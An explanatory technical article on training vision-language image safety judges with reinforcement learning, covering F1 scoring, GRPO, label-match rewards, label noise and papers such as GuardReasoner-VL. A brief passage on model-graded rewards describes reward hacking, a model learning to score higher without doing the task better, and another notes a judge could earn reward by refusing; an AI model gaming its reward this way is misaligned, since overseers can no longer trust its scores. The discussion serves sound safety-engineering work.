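# Training image safety judges with reinforcement learning, and designing the reward

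## What an image safety judge is and how reinforcement learning trains one

An image safety judge is a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) that decides whether an image is acceptable. Many papers call it a guard model or a guardrail. Online platforms use safety judges to find harmful uploads, developers of image generators use them to block harmful pictures before users see them, and companies that run chat assistants use them to screen both users' messages and the assistant's replies. Most early judges learned by copying labelled examples. Since 2025, several groups have trained them with reinforcement learning. In this method, the judge produces its own answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, so what the judge learns depends heavily on what the reward measures.

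### Inputs and outputs

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three judging tasks by what the judge receives: the image alone, the image with a user's request, or the image with the request and an assistant's response. The right verdict can change from one task to the next. For example, a photograph of a pharmacy shelf is harmless, but a request to identify which two boxes on it make a lethal mixture is harmful. If the assistant declines that request, its response is harmless.

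The output always includes a verdict, usually safe or unsafe. Many judges add a harm category, such as violence or self-harm, and some add an explanation of the verdict. A few give a more detailed verdict than safe or unsafe. For example, the judge that Wang and colleagues trained picks one of five ordered levels and also returns a risk score from 0 to 100.

Older image classifiers do a narrower job. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes them as typically joining an image feature extractor to a small component that assigns the image to a class. They take no text, and their training fixes what they can detect. NudeNet, a popular one, covers only sexual content. A safety judge can read its list of forbidden content in the prompt, which may make it possible to change the list without retraining.

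A safety judge also differs from an assistant trained to refuse. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safety training, which changes the assistant's own weights, from a judge, which separately filters the assistant's inputs and outputs. Users receive an assistant's refusals, so the assistant's reward has to weigh usefulness against harm, while a judge's reward only has to reflect whether its verdict is accurate. Some products combine the two. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes SafeLLaVA, an assistant with a small built-in classifier that checks images against 20 harm categories while the assistant answers questions about them. General assistants asked to act as judges sometimes refuse to classify the image at all. Qu and colleagues counted such refusals as "unsafe" verdicts.

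### Precision, recall and F1

Nearly every result in this field is an F1 score. To see how one is calculated, suppose a judge evaluates 200 images, 50 of which are actually unsafe.

| | Verdict: unsafe | Verdict: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe image | 40 | 10 |
| Safe image | 20 | 130 |

Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unsafe, here 40 out of 60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of unsafe images that the judge flagged, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73. A judge that called every image safe would be right on 150 of the 200 images but have an F1 score of zero, because it flagged none of the unsafe ones. The false-positive rate measures over-flagging. It is the share of safe images that the judge flagged, here 20 out of 150, or 13%.

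F1 depends on the mix of images as well as on the judge. If the same judge, with the same recall and false-positive rate, screens 10,000 uploads of which 100 are unsafe, it catches 80 of the unsafe images but also flags 1,320 harmless ones. Its precision falls to 0.06 and its F1 to 0.11. Benchmarks tend to contain a much higher proportion of unsafe images than ordinary uploads do, so a benchmark F1 of 0.8 does not predict how well a judge will perform on a platform.

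### The classifiers and judges that came first

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench to test image classifiers. They used 158 keywords to search LAION-5B, a dataset of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated ones, and three of them labelled the results. After they discarded blurry and unidentifiable pictures, 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images remained. The unsafe images fall into 11 categories from OpenAI's rules for its image generator DALL·E. Although the annotators had read the same definitions, they agreed only 78% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70.

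The five classifiers in the test did poorly outside their specialities. A common pairing, NudeNet with the broader classifier Q16, reached an F1 of 0.665 across the categories it covers. No system scored above 0.533 on hateful images. One filter for sexual content dropped from 0.833 on real photographs to 0.727 on AI-generated pictures. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's general-purpose vision-language model, did best overall, but its F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on the wording of the prompt, and classifying 1,000 images cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. Those systems are long out of date, but the images are still used to train and test judges.

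Two judges from 2024 set the pattern that later ones follow or react against. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) trained models to return a safety rating, one of nine harm categories and a written rationale for a single image. Its dataset held 5,466 examples with human ratings and categories. A model wrote the rationales after seeing the human rating and category, because rationales written without them were often incoherent or ignored the content policy (the written rules that define what counts as unsafe). LlavaGuard therefore learned to imitate explanations written to justify a known verdict.

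*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) presents Meta's model of the same name, which screens conversations about images for 13 kinds of hazard. On Meta's internal test, the model had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.92 when judging an assistant's responses, but a recall of only 0.62 when judging users' requests. To show why requests are harder to judge, Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who sends a photograph of several objects and asks "how do I buy this". Whether the request is safe depends on which object the user means. GPT-4o, prompted to act as the judge, flagged 48.5% of the harmless requests, compared with 5.2% for Llama Guard 3 Vision.

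That same judge fails almost completely when it is given an image with no conversation around it. Wang and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.0 on three image-only test sets, and Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) measured 0.48 out of 100 on one of the same sets in *GuardReasoner-VL*. Scores this low mean the judge caught almost none of the unsafe images. It probably fails because every hazard definition begins with the word "Responses", and an image on its own is not a response to anything.

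### Judges in use in 2026

Current image judges differ mainly in how they reach a verdict. Some output a label immediately. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA judge with 4 billion parameters that labels an image with text in 76 milliseconds. Operators can also have it write out its reasoning first, which helps with audits but does not reliably raise F1. Its main source of false positives is documents, because scanned forms look like private information. Other judges compute a score and compare it with a threshold. *Shieldstral* (2026) does this with a 3-billion-parameter model and a threshold of 0.5. A third group always reasons before answering, and it includes most of the judges trained by reinforcement learning. GuardReasoner-VL was trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, while ProGuard used reinforcement learning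 alone. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) also lists separate judges for video and "omni" judges that aim to cover every medium at once. According to *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a judge that reads its rules afresh each time, most multimodal judges still apply a fixed set of rules.

Wang and colleagues ran many of these on the same tests. Their averages, as F1 on the unsafe class in percent, look like this:

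| Judge | Training | Images and requests (5 sets) | Responses (2 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, 11B | imitation | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| LlavaGuard v1.2, 7B | imitation | 60.4 | 46.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5, 4B | imitation | 68.2 | 73.9 |
| ProGuard, 7B | reinforcement learning | 75.0 | 72.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7B | both | 78.0 | 62.8 |
| SafeAtlas Guard, 8B | imitation, plus a scoring component | 80.6 | 77.7 |

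This table does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the judges also differ in data, size and underlying model. Wang and colleagues tuned the decision threshold of their own judge, shown in the bottom row, on validation data, which is not possible with a judge that only prints "safe" or "unsafe". One of the five sets comes from the GuardReasoner-VL team and another from the LlavaGuard team, whose judge, as expected, scores best on it. Measuring the contribution of the training method requires comparing judges that differ only in how they were trained.

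### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the imitation method. Each training example pairs an input $x$ (the instructions, the image and any text) with a target answer $y$, and training lowers

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the target. If the judge gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9 it is 0.11. Each update nudges the weights toward the target text.

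This is ordinary classification when the target is only a label, but when the target also contains reasoning, the loss covers every word of the reasoning too. Liu and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o write reasoning for 123,000 examples. The verdict is then only a few words at the end of a long text, so most of the training signal is about matching GPT-4o's wording. The judge is also never trained on its own answers, so training doesn't correct the mistakes it tends to make.

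In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on the same underlying model. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. On UnsafeBench, the untrained model scored 72.8, and training raised the score to 90.3 with SFT and 86.9 with reinforcement learning. They then had the judges, which had all trained on single images, choose the safer of two images. An SFT judge trained on several tasks at once scored 49.4, about what guessing would give, while the untrained model scored 73.1. The multi-task judge trained with reinforcement learning scored 82.2.

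Wu and colleagues conclude that SFT makes a judge memorise the format, while reinforcement learning teaches it the underlying judgement. The gap between the two methods is too large to ignore, but the experiment does not fully support this explanation. The SFT judges were trained to fit the human labels, whereas the reinforcement-learning judges wrote out reasoning before answering, so the comparison varies both the training method and the use of written reasoning.

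### Group Relative Policy Optimization, step by step

Most reinforcement learning for judges uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO drops that network and compares the model's answers to one another.

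For each input, the model being trained samples a group of $G$ answers, which differ because sampling is partly random. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

**Scoring.** The reward function gives each answer a number $r_i$.

**Computing advantages.** Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

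where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation.

If a judge gives four verdicts on an unsafe image and three are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct verdict gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The rarer outcome always gets the advantage with the larger magnitude, so if only one verdict were correct, it would get +1.73 and each wrong one would get −0.58.

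If all four answers in a group are correct, or all four are wrong, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The formula then divides zero by zero, and *AgentMath* (2025) shows the usual remedy, which is to add a tiny constant to the standard deviation.) *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a reward that scores most of a group alike removes the group's contribution, however many of its answers were wrong. This is a practical problem for safety judges because the verdict has two values and many images are easy. If each sampled verdict on an image has a 95% chance of being right, all four will be right 81% of the time. With a group of 16, that falls to 44%, but this requires sampling four times as many verdicts.

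**Updating.** Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Write $\rho_i$ for the probability of answer $i$ under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it. GRPO maximises the expected value of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

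The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, making a correct answer more likely stops improving the objective once the answer is 20% more likely than when the model sampled it. Likewise, making a wrong answer less likely stops improving the objective once it is 20% less likely. But if an update makes the wrong answer more likely, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the full penalty applies. Clipping matters only when developers take several updates from one batch of samples, because otherwise the ratio stays at 1.

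The last term is the optional penalty for drift. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answers of the model in training ($\pi_\theta$) have moved from those of a frozen reference model ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$), usually the starting model. $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight, which was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Older methods subtract this penalty from the reward. GRPO puts it directly into the loss, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the penalty does not change the advantages.

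Developers of safety judges disagree about whether to keep the penalty. Yu and colleagues keep it, while Liu and colleagues drop it to give the judge more freedom to change. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when the reward arrived rarely and only at the end, GRPO without the penalty got worse as training went on. That experiment trained small models from scratch and measured drift from the most recent sampling snapshot, so it is only weak evidence about training that starts from a capable vision-language model.

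In the version of GRPO that scores whole answers, every word of an answer receives the same advantage. If a judge misreads the picture, reasons badly and still reaches the right verdict, training reinforces these errors along with the verdict. This is a bigger risk for a judge with two possible verdicts, where a random guess is right half the time, than in mathematics, where a wrong argument seldom reaches the right number.

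### Where the reward comes from

GRPO requires a numerical reward for each answer and uses it the same way whatever its source. A rule-based reward comes from a fixed check, such as whether the answer matches a label. Wu and colleagues give 1 for a verdict that matches the human label and 0 otherwise, give another 1 or 0 for following the required layout, and take a weighted sum of the two. Such a check takes little compute, is repeatable, and does not reward an answer for being fluently written.

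The reward is only as reliable as the label, and safety labels are less certain than answers to the mathematics problems for which GRPO was designed. An image's label records what some annotators thought of it under a particular set of definitions, and the UnsafeBench annotators, as noted, did not always agree. Many newer datasets take their labels from models. When Wang and colleagues had people re-label 600 examples on the five-level scale, the original model-generated labels matched the usual human choice 52.5% of the time and fell within one level of it 83.8% of the time. If the label was wrong in the earlier group with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, the only correct verdict has an advantage of −1.73, and the update discourages it more strongly than it encourages any of the others.

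A model-graded reward is a score that another model gives after reading the answer. It can assess things that no simple rule can check, such as whether the man in the picture is holding the knife that the explanation mentions. *SafeCap* (2026), which trains an assistant and not a judge, combines a reward that is easy to check with a model-graded one. For the first, the assistant writes a caption for the image, a frozen text-only model answers the user from that caption, and the caption is rewarded if the two models' answers agree on whether the request is safe. The second grades the assistant's answer for usefulness and risk against a written rubric, and *SafeCap* acknowledges that it is not fully verifiable. A grader can be wrong, and a model trained against it for long enough may learn to give answers that score higher without doing the task any better, which is one form of reward hacking.

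## Rewarding a correct verdict

The simplest way to reward a safety judge is to compare its verdict with the image's label. If $\hat y$ is the verdict and $y$ is the label, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat y = y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Nothing else in the answer affects the score, so a right verdict reached on the wrong grounds still earns 1.

This reward also shapes how the judge handles images it is unsure about. Take a set of images that the judge cannot tell apart, and suppose that a share $p$ of them have the label "unsafe". If the judge flags each one with probability $s$, its average reward is

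$$sp + (1-s)(1-p).$$

For any given $p$ this is a straight line in $s$, so the best choice is at one end. The judge should flag all of these images if $p$ is above 0.5 and none if it is below. With $p = 0.6$, flagging all of them earns 0.6 on average, while flagging a random 60% earns 0.52.

SFT on bare labels, by contrast, has its lowest loss when the judge's probability of answering "unsafe" equals $p$. An operator can use that probability as a risk estimate and choose a stricter or looser threshold after training. The label-match reward pushes the same probability toward 0 or 1, which gradually destroys the estimate. A penalty for drift or a short training run limits the damage.

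### Recognising a harmful thing and calling it unsafe

A judge can give a wrong verdict because it does not recognise what the picture shows, or because it recognises the content but does not treat it as unsafe. *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts* (Qu, Backes and Zhang, 2025) tests for these two failures separately, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the verdicts.

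Qu and colleagues started from UnsafeBench, which Qu had helped build, and split its category definitions into 75 concepts, such as swastikas, cyberbullying and arson. For each concept, they retrieved the 50 unsafe images that matched it most closely. Three annotators checked these images, leaving 1,567 that clearly showed the intended concept.

In the recognition test, a model saw an image and chose the concept it showed from four options. LLaVA-7B, an open general-purpose assistant, was right 93% of the time. In the safety test, the model answered questions such as whether the image was safe to view on social media, and LLaVA-7B called only 37% of the same images unsafe. When the question named the concept in words and came with a blank image, it called 94.5% of the concepts unsafe. Most of the other seven models also did far better with words than with pictures. Qu and colleagues examined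 the errors and found that models often described ordinary parts of a scene and ignored the offensive part. For example, when shown a picture of cyberbullying, LLaVA-7B described the person and the laptop but did not mention the words "You Loser".

The recognition score probably makes the gap look larger than it is. The three wrong options always came from other harm categories, so a rough idea of the picture was often enough to choose the right one. The score also leaves out replies that chose no option, which made up a third of all replies across the eight models. In one example, the untrained LLaVA-7B failed to recognize a Confederate flag, called it the national flag of the United States, and judged it safe for that reason.

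### Taking the reward from the model's own answer

Qu and colleagues then trained LLaVA-7B with PPO, the older alternative to GRPO. LLaVA-7B is an assistant, but the task was a judge's: given an image and a question about its safety, return the right verdict. The model answered in free sentences, so a program could not simply compare two words. A small text classifier read each answer and estimated the probability that it meant "safe", "unsafe" or neither. The main part of the reward was

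$$r = \log P(\text{correct verdict} \mid \text{answer}).$$

If the classifier is 99% sure that the answer states the correct verdict, the reward is −0.01. If it is only 1% sure, the reward is −4.6. This reward is almost a label match, with some allowance for vague answers. It required no human ratings of answers, and PPO could begin without a round of SFT. The researchers only had to label 480 answers by hand to train and test the classifier, which reached an accuracy of 0.99.

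The classifier sees the answer but not the image, so it cannot check the answer's claims about the image. It also counts a refusal as an "unsafe" verdict, so a model could earn a high reward on unsafe images by declining to discuss them. The researchers added a bonus for length to discourage bare answers such as "No". Changing the size of this bonus changed how varied the answers were but hardly affected accuracy.

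The experiments compared PPO with SFT and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The main test had 345 unsafe images and 345 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures of objects and animals. Two outside datasets, SMID (morally positive or negative images) and NSFW (sexual images), tested how well the training carried over. The table's figures are all percentages, and its last column averages two benchmarks of general ability.

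| LLaVA-7B | Unsafe images correct | Safe images correct | SMID | NSFW | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.0 | 96.2 | 67.4 | 95.8 | 70.8 |
| SFT | 97.4 | 98.0 | 63.0 | 98.8 | 55.8 |
| DPO | 31.3 | 98.3 | 58.6 | 93.6 | 65.6 |
| PPO | 88.4 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 99.6 | 68.7 |

PPO raised the share of unsafe images that the model caught from 51% to 88%, with little loss of general ability. SFT was more accurate on the main test but fell below the untrained model on SMID. PPO also raised the rate of false alarms on ordinary photographs from 3.8% to 7.8%, whereas SFT lowered it to 2.0%.

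Qu and colleagues trained the SFT model on answers written from a fixed template, which stated the verdict and named the concept, because GPT-4V often refused to write example answers about unsafe images. The template gave SFT information that PPO never received, since the PPO reward depended only on the verdict and the length. It also taught the model to answer everything in one rigid form, which probably explains part of its loss of general ability. In a human evaluation of 100 answers per method, the SFT answers scored 5 out of 5 for soundness but only 2.0 for informativeness, while the PPO answers scored 4.7 on both.

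### Does reinforcement learning beat imitation?

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on image safety using GRPO and a newer, larger model. They trained judges on image safety, with UnsafeBench as the data, and on five other tasks covering image quality and whether a picture matches a text. When each judge learned a single task, reinforcement learning beat SFT on every task except safety, where SFT led by about three points. Training one judge on all six tasks lowered the safety scores slightly, to 85.2 with reinforcement learning and 89.5 with SFT.

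Wu and colleagues suspect that SFT did well on safety by memorising patterns that the training and test images share. This is plausible because their prompt gives the judge each image's category, description and source along with the image. If unsafe images are more common in some categories or sources than in others, a judge can learn to use those differences as a shortcut. Both kinds of judge had this information, but SFT may exploit it more readily. Because of this extra information, these scores are not comparable with those of judges that see only the image.

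On safety, both studies found that SFT did better on images like those in training and that reinforcement learning did better when the test changed. Qu and colleagues tested a new kind of image. Wu and colleagues tested a new question format, and their SFT judge dropped to chance when it had to choose the safer of two images.

The reward may not explain this result, because the LLaVA-7B experiment has a confound similar to the one in the study by Wu and colleagues, where only the judges trained by reinforcement learning wrote out reasoning. In the LLaVA-7B experiment, the SFT model learned a fixed template while the PPO model wrote freely, and writing freely could by itself keep a model more flexible. A fairer comparison would start with a judge that has already learned, through SFT, to write out varied reasoning, and then add reinforcement learning.

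### GuardReasoner-VL

Liu and colleagues built GuardReasoner-VL in that order. They describe an earlier judge, Beaver-Guard-V, as a product of reinforcement learning too, but its developers, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), write in *Safe RLHF-V* that they fine-tuned it on safety labels. They describe reinforcement learning only for the assistant they trained in the same project, so Beaver-Guard-V's results are not evidence about training judges with rewards.

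GuardReasoner-VL judges both a user's request and an assistant's response, and the request can be text, an image or both. Of its 123,096 training examples, 63,799 are text only, 46,030 combine text with an image and 13,267 are images alone. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for each example, in about five steps on average. The prompt gave GPT-4o the labels and instructed it to reach them without mentioning that it knew them. Wherever a label was wrong, GPT-4o was therefore instructed to argue for the wrong verdict.

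Liu and colleagues began with a supervised stage, training the judge to reproduce this reasoning and the final verdicts in three passes over the data. They did this with two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

**Choosing hard examples.** They then ran the judge four times on every training example and kept only the examples it got wrong all four times. Together with some merged examples, described below, these made about 12,000 inputs for reinforcement learning. Merged examples were 20% of the inputs, so roughly 9,600 were originals, or 8% of the corpus.

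Selecting examples this way avoids using computation on easy inputs, where every sampled answer is correct and GRPO gives the judge no training signal. Groups in which every answer is wrong give no signal either, but an input that the judge failed in all four selection runs can still get a correct answer during training, when the judge sampled 16 answers per input with more randomness. If the judge has a 10% chance of answering an input correctly, it will fail all four selection runs 66% of the time, but a group of 16 answers will contain at least one correct answer 81% of the time.

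Liu and colleagues made more hard examples by joining the texts of two inputs and combining their images into one. They labeled the result "harmful" if either original was harmful. For instance, a hateful meme placed next to a holiday photograph makes a harmful input, though half of it is innocent. The aim is to teach the judge to find harm amid mostly harmless material.

This rule makes harmful labels more common. If half the original inputs are harmful, three quarters of the merged ones will be. It can also produce wrong labels, because two harmless inputs may be harmful together. For example, a photograph of household chemicals and a question about which substances are dangerous to mix could each be harmless in their original setting, so the rule would label the combination harmless.

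**Changing the clip range.** Liu and colleagues begin with GRPO's clipping limit at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and shrink it as training proceeds, to encourage exploration early and smaller adjustments later. At step $s$ of $S$, the limit is

$$B_s = \varepsilon \prod_{i=1}^{s} \frac{S-i}{S}.$$

This product falls quickly, although they describe the reduction as gradual. In a run of 100 steps, the limit would drop to 0.11 after 10 steps, 0.02 after 20, and almost zero after 50. If the code follows the printed formula, the limit is very tight for most of the run.

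**The reward.** The judge returns one verdict on the request and another on the response. Each verdict scores 1 if it matches its label and 0 if it does not, and the basic reward is

$$r_{\text{safety}} = I_{\text{format}} \times (0.5\, r_{\text{request}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{response}}).$$

$I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. A well-formatted answer scores 1 if both verdicts are right, 0.5 if one is right and 0 if neither is. Liu and colleagues then adjust this score for the length of the reasoning.

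Averaging the scores for the two verdicts gives partial credit but hides which verdict was correct. Suppose two answers in a group of four judge only the request correctly, and the other two judge only the response correctly. All four score 0.5, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the group, even though each answer contains a mistake that another avoided. Computing a separate advantage for each verdict would preserve that information.

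### What GuardReasoner-VL achieved

The image-only test, HarmImageTest, has 3,295 images. The F1 scores, in percent, were as follows.

| | Untrained Qwen2.5-VL | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 48.66 | 70.93 |
| 7B | 43.88 | 70.84 |

The 7B model's gain of 27 points is large, but the test favoured the trained model. Liu and colleagues pooled images from UnsafeBench, two collections of hateful memes and two other datasets, then used 80% for training and kept 20% for testing. The judge had therefore trained on images from the same sources as the test images, labelled by the same conventions, while the untrained model had not. The test shows that GuardReasoner-VL learned how these collections label harm, but it gives little indication of how the judge would do on images from other sources.

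The same applies to SPA-VL, a dataset of images paired with requests and responses. The 7B judge scored 85.60 on requests, against 66.02 for the untrained model, and 73.22 on responses, against 60.00. It had trained on half of SPA-VL's training set. The paper's headline figure is the judge's average lead of 19.27 points, across all text and image tests, over the runner-up, the untrained 7B model it started from.

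These before-and-after scores combine the effects of both training stages. Liu and colleagues also tested partial versions of the judge. SFT with written reasoning scored higher than SFT on verdicts alone, and the full judge, which added reinforcement learning, scored highest. The full judge's gain over SFT with written reasoning is better evidence for reinforcement learning than a comparison with a template-trained model, because both judges wrote out their reasoning. The score also fell when the researchers removed any one of the merged examples, the shrinking clip range or the length adjustment.

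But the second stage changed the training examples as well as the objective. It trained the judge further on the inputs that had been hardest for it, and on merged inputs that were new to it. None of the versions tested gave the SFT judge more supervised training on those same inputs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the choice of examples, and this experiment can't show how much.

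### When one kind of error costs more

A label-match reward treats every mistake alike, but a platform usually does not. Let a missed harmful image cost $m$ and a false alarm cost $f$. If an image has probability $p$ of being harmful, leaving it up costs $pm$ on average, and flagging it costs $(1-p)f$. Flagging is cheaper when $pm > (1-p)f$, or

$$p > \frac{f}{f+m}.$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the same as under the label-match reward. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1. The right ratio depends on what happens after the judge flags an image. A false alarm does little harm if a moderator takes a quick look, and much more if the platform automatically suspends the user's account.

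Safety judges with similar F1 scores can make very different errors, as two versions of Beaver-Guard-V show. Ji and colleagues trained one version to answer only safe or unsafe, and another to also grade harm as minor, moderate or severe. On their test, the two-way version had an F1 score of 0.84 and the graded version 0.88. The two-way version missed 7% of harmful cases and flagged 47% of harmless ones, while the graded version missed 13% and flagged 20%.

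If these rates held for 1,000 cases, 50 of them harmful, the two-way judge would miss about 3 fewer harmful cases and raise about 257 more false alarms. It would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 86 times as bad as a false alarm. On the original test, where nearly two thirds of the cases were harmful, that threshold was below 3. Few platforms could run a filter that flags 47% of harmless cases, a false-positive rate that Ji and colleagues call low.

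The obvious way to build $m$ and $f$ into training is to give a reward of $m$ for correctly flagging an unsafe image, $f$ for correctly passing a safe one, and zero for a mistake. The expected reward is then $pm$ for flagging and $(1-p)f$ for passing, and comparing the two gives the desired threshold.

With standard GRPO, however, this has no effect. All the answers in a group concern the same image and therefore have the same label. Take an unsafe image with $m = 9$ and four verdicts, three of them correct. The rewards are 9, 9, 9 and 0, with a mean of 6.75 and a standard deviation of 3.90. The advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, exactly what they were when the rewards were 1, 1, 1 and 0. In general, if a share $q$ of the verdicts in a group is correct, the advantages are

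$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

The size of the reward appears in neither expression. Dividing by the group's standard deviation has cancelled it.

Developers can avoid this by multiplying the advantages by the cost after computing them, by leaving out the division, or by showing the judge unsafe images more often. The cancellation is also incomplete when a reward has several parts. In GuardReasoner-VL's reward, changing the two weights of 0.5 would affect the advantages only in groups where both the request verdicts and the response verdicts varied.

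### The share of unsafe images

Most images uploaded to a typical platform are harmless, so a label-match reward does little to teach a judge to catch the unsafe ones. If 5% of the training images are unsafe, a judge that always answers "safe" gets an average reward of 0.95. The example judge from the discussion of F1, which caught 80% of unsafe images and flagged 13% of safe ones, is more useful but would get only 0.86 on the same data.

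Once a judge has drifted toward always answering "safe", GRPO makes it hard to recover. If all the sampled verdicts on an unsafe image are "safe", their rewards are identical and the group has no effect on training. Suppose the judge still flags any image 2% of the time. Only 28% of groups of 16 verdicts on an unsafe image will then include a flag. A lone correct flag gets a large advantage, +3.87, but a lone flag on a safe image gets −3.87. With 19 safe images for every unsafe one, these penalties are 19 times as common as the rewards. Training will therefore push the judge further toward "safe" unless it already flags unsafe images noticeably more often than safe ones.

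Developers avoid this by training on a much larger share of unsafe images than a platform would see. Qu and colleagues used equal numbers of safe and unsafe images, and about 40% of the UnsafeBench images that Wu and colleagues used for training are unsafe. Liu and colleagues used only part of one collection to make the numbers of harmful and harmless images from it more equal.

Balancing the data implicitly sets how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. A judge trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe images does best to flag an image if it looks more typical of unsafe images than of safe ones. On a platform where 5% of images are unsafe, an image that looks equally typical of both classes has a 5% chance of being unsafe, so the judge's effective threshold is 0.05. By the formula above, that threshold is right if a miss should count 19 times as much as a false alarm. Some platforms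 might want that ratio, but a developer who balances the data only to make training work chooses it unintentionally.

If 5% of images were unsafe and the rest resembled the ImageNet photographs, only 37% of the images flagged by the PPO-trained LLaVA-7B would be unsafe, slightly below the 41% for the untrained model. The figure would be 72% for the SFT model, which trained on the same balanced images, so the balanced data alone does not explain PPO's extra false alarms. Real uploads would also include many harmless pictures that look more suspicious than a typical ImageNet photograph, so all three figures are probably too high.

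### Wrong labels

When a label is wrong, the label-match reward penalises the correct verdict. How much this matters depends on whether the label errors are random or systematic.

Random errors mostly slow training down. If the label of an image changes from safe to unsafe, every 1 in the group becomes a 0 and every 0 becomes a 1, which reverses the sign of every advantage. Leaving clipping aside, the update is then the exact opposite of what it would have been. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, regardless of what the images show, the average update is therefore

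$$(1-\eta)U + \eta(-U) = (1-2\eta)\,U,$$

where $U$ is the update that correct labels would give. With 20% of the labels wrong, the average push is 60% as strong but still points the right way. A judge with enough varied data could learn more accurate verdicts than its labels contain, provided that it does not memorise individual images.

Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. Suppose a labelling model mistakes most surgical photographs for gore. The label error rate $\eta$ for those images is above 0.5, so the average update points the wrong way and the judge learns to flag surgery. More data of the same kind reinforces the mistake. If the same model also labelled the test set, the judge's F1 score will rise as the judge learns the error.

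There is good reason to expect patterns in how annotators disagree. When annotators for Qu and colleagues judged whether an image showed a particular concept, a narrower question than whether it was unsafe, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.83 for harassment but only 0.51 for sexual content. Ji and colleagues found that annotators of images paired with text reached different conclusions because they focused on different parts of the picture. Ji and colleagues added severity grades partly to make the labels more consistent.

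Selecting hard examples can make the problem worse. If 3% of the labels in GuardReasoner-VL's training data were wrong, and the judge correctly contradicted 80% of those labels in all four runs, those examples would make up 2.4% of the corpus. The selection kept only about 8% of the corpus, so wrong labels would account for nearly a third of the original examples used in reinforcement learning. The 3% and 80% are invented for illustration, and the 80% may well be too high, since the judge had already seen the same labels three times during SFT and could have memorised some of the errors. Still, any method that selects examples where the judge repeatedly disagrees with the label will also select examples where the label is wrong.

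One response is to reward a verdict by the share of annotators who agree with it. If two of three annotators call an image unsafe, "unsafe" earns 2/3 and "safe" earns 1/3. But this scaling cancels out, as the cost weights do. The group still contains only two reward values, so after division by the standard deviation, a disputed image affects the judge as much as a unanimous one. Without the division, the disputed image would have a third of the effect, which is presumably what the developer wanted.

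A more direct remedy is for people to re-check the labels of the selected examples before reinforcement learning begins. For GuardReasoner-VL, that would have meant reviewing about 9,600 examples instead of 123,000, and any wrong labels would have been much easier to find among them than in the full corpus.

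## Rewarding format and reasoning length

Most judges trained by reinforcement learning write out their reasoning before the verdict, so developers often add reward terms for the answer's format or length. One argument for reasoning first is that language models produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can draw on all the earlier ones. A judge that has already written that a man is pointing a gun at a cashier can use that description when it chooses the verdict. Written reasoning also helps moderators, who cannot check the grounds for a verdict given without it.

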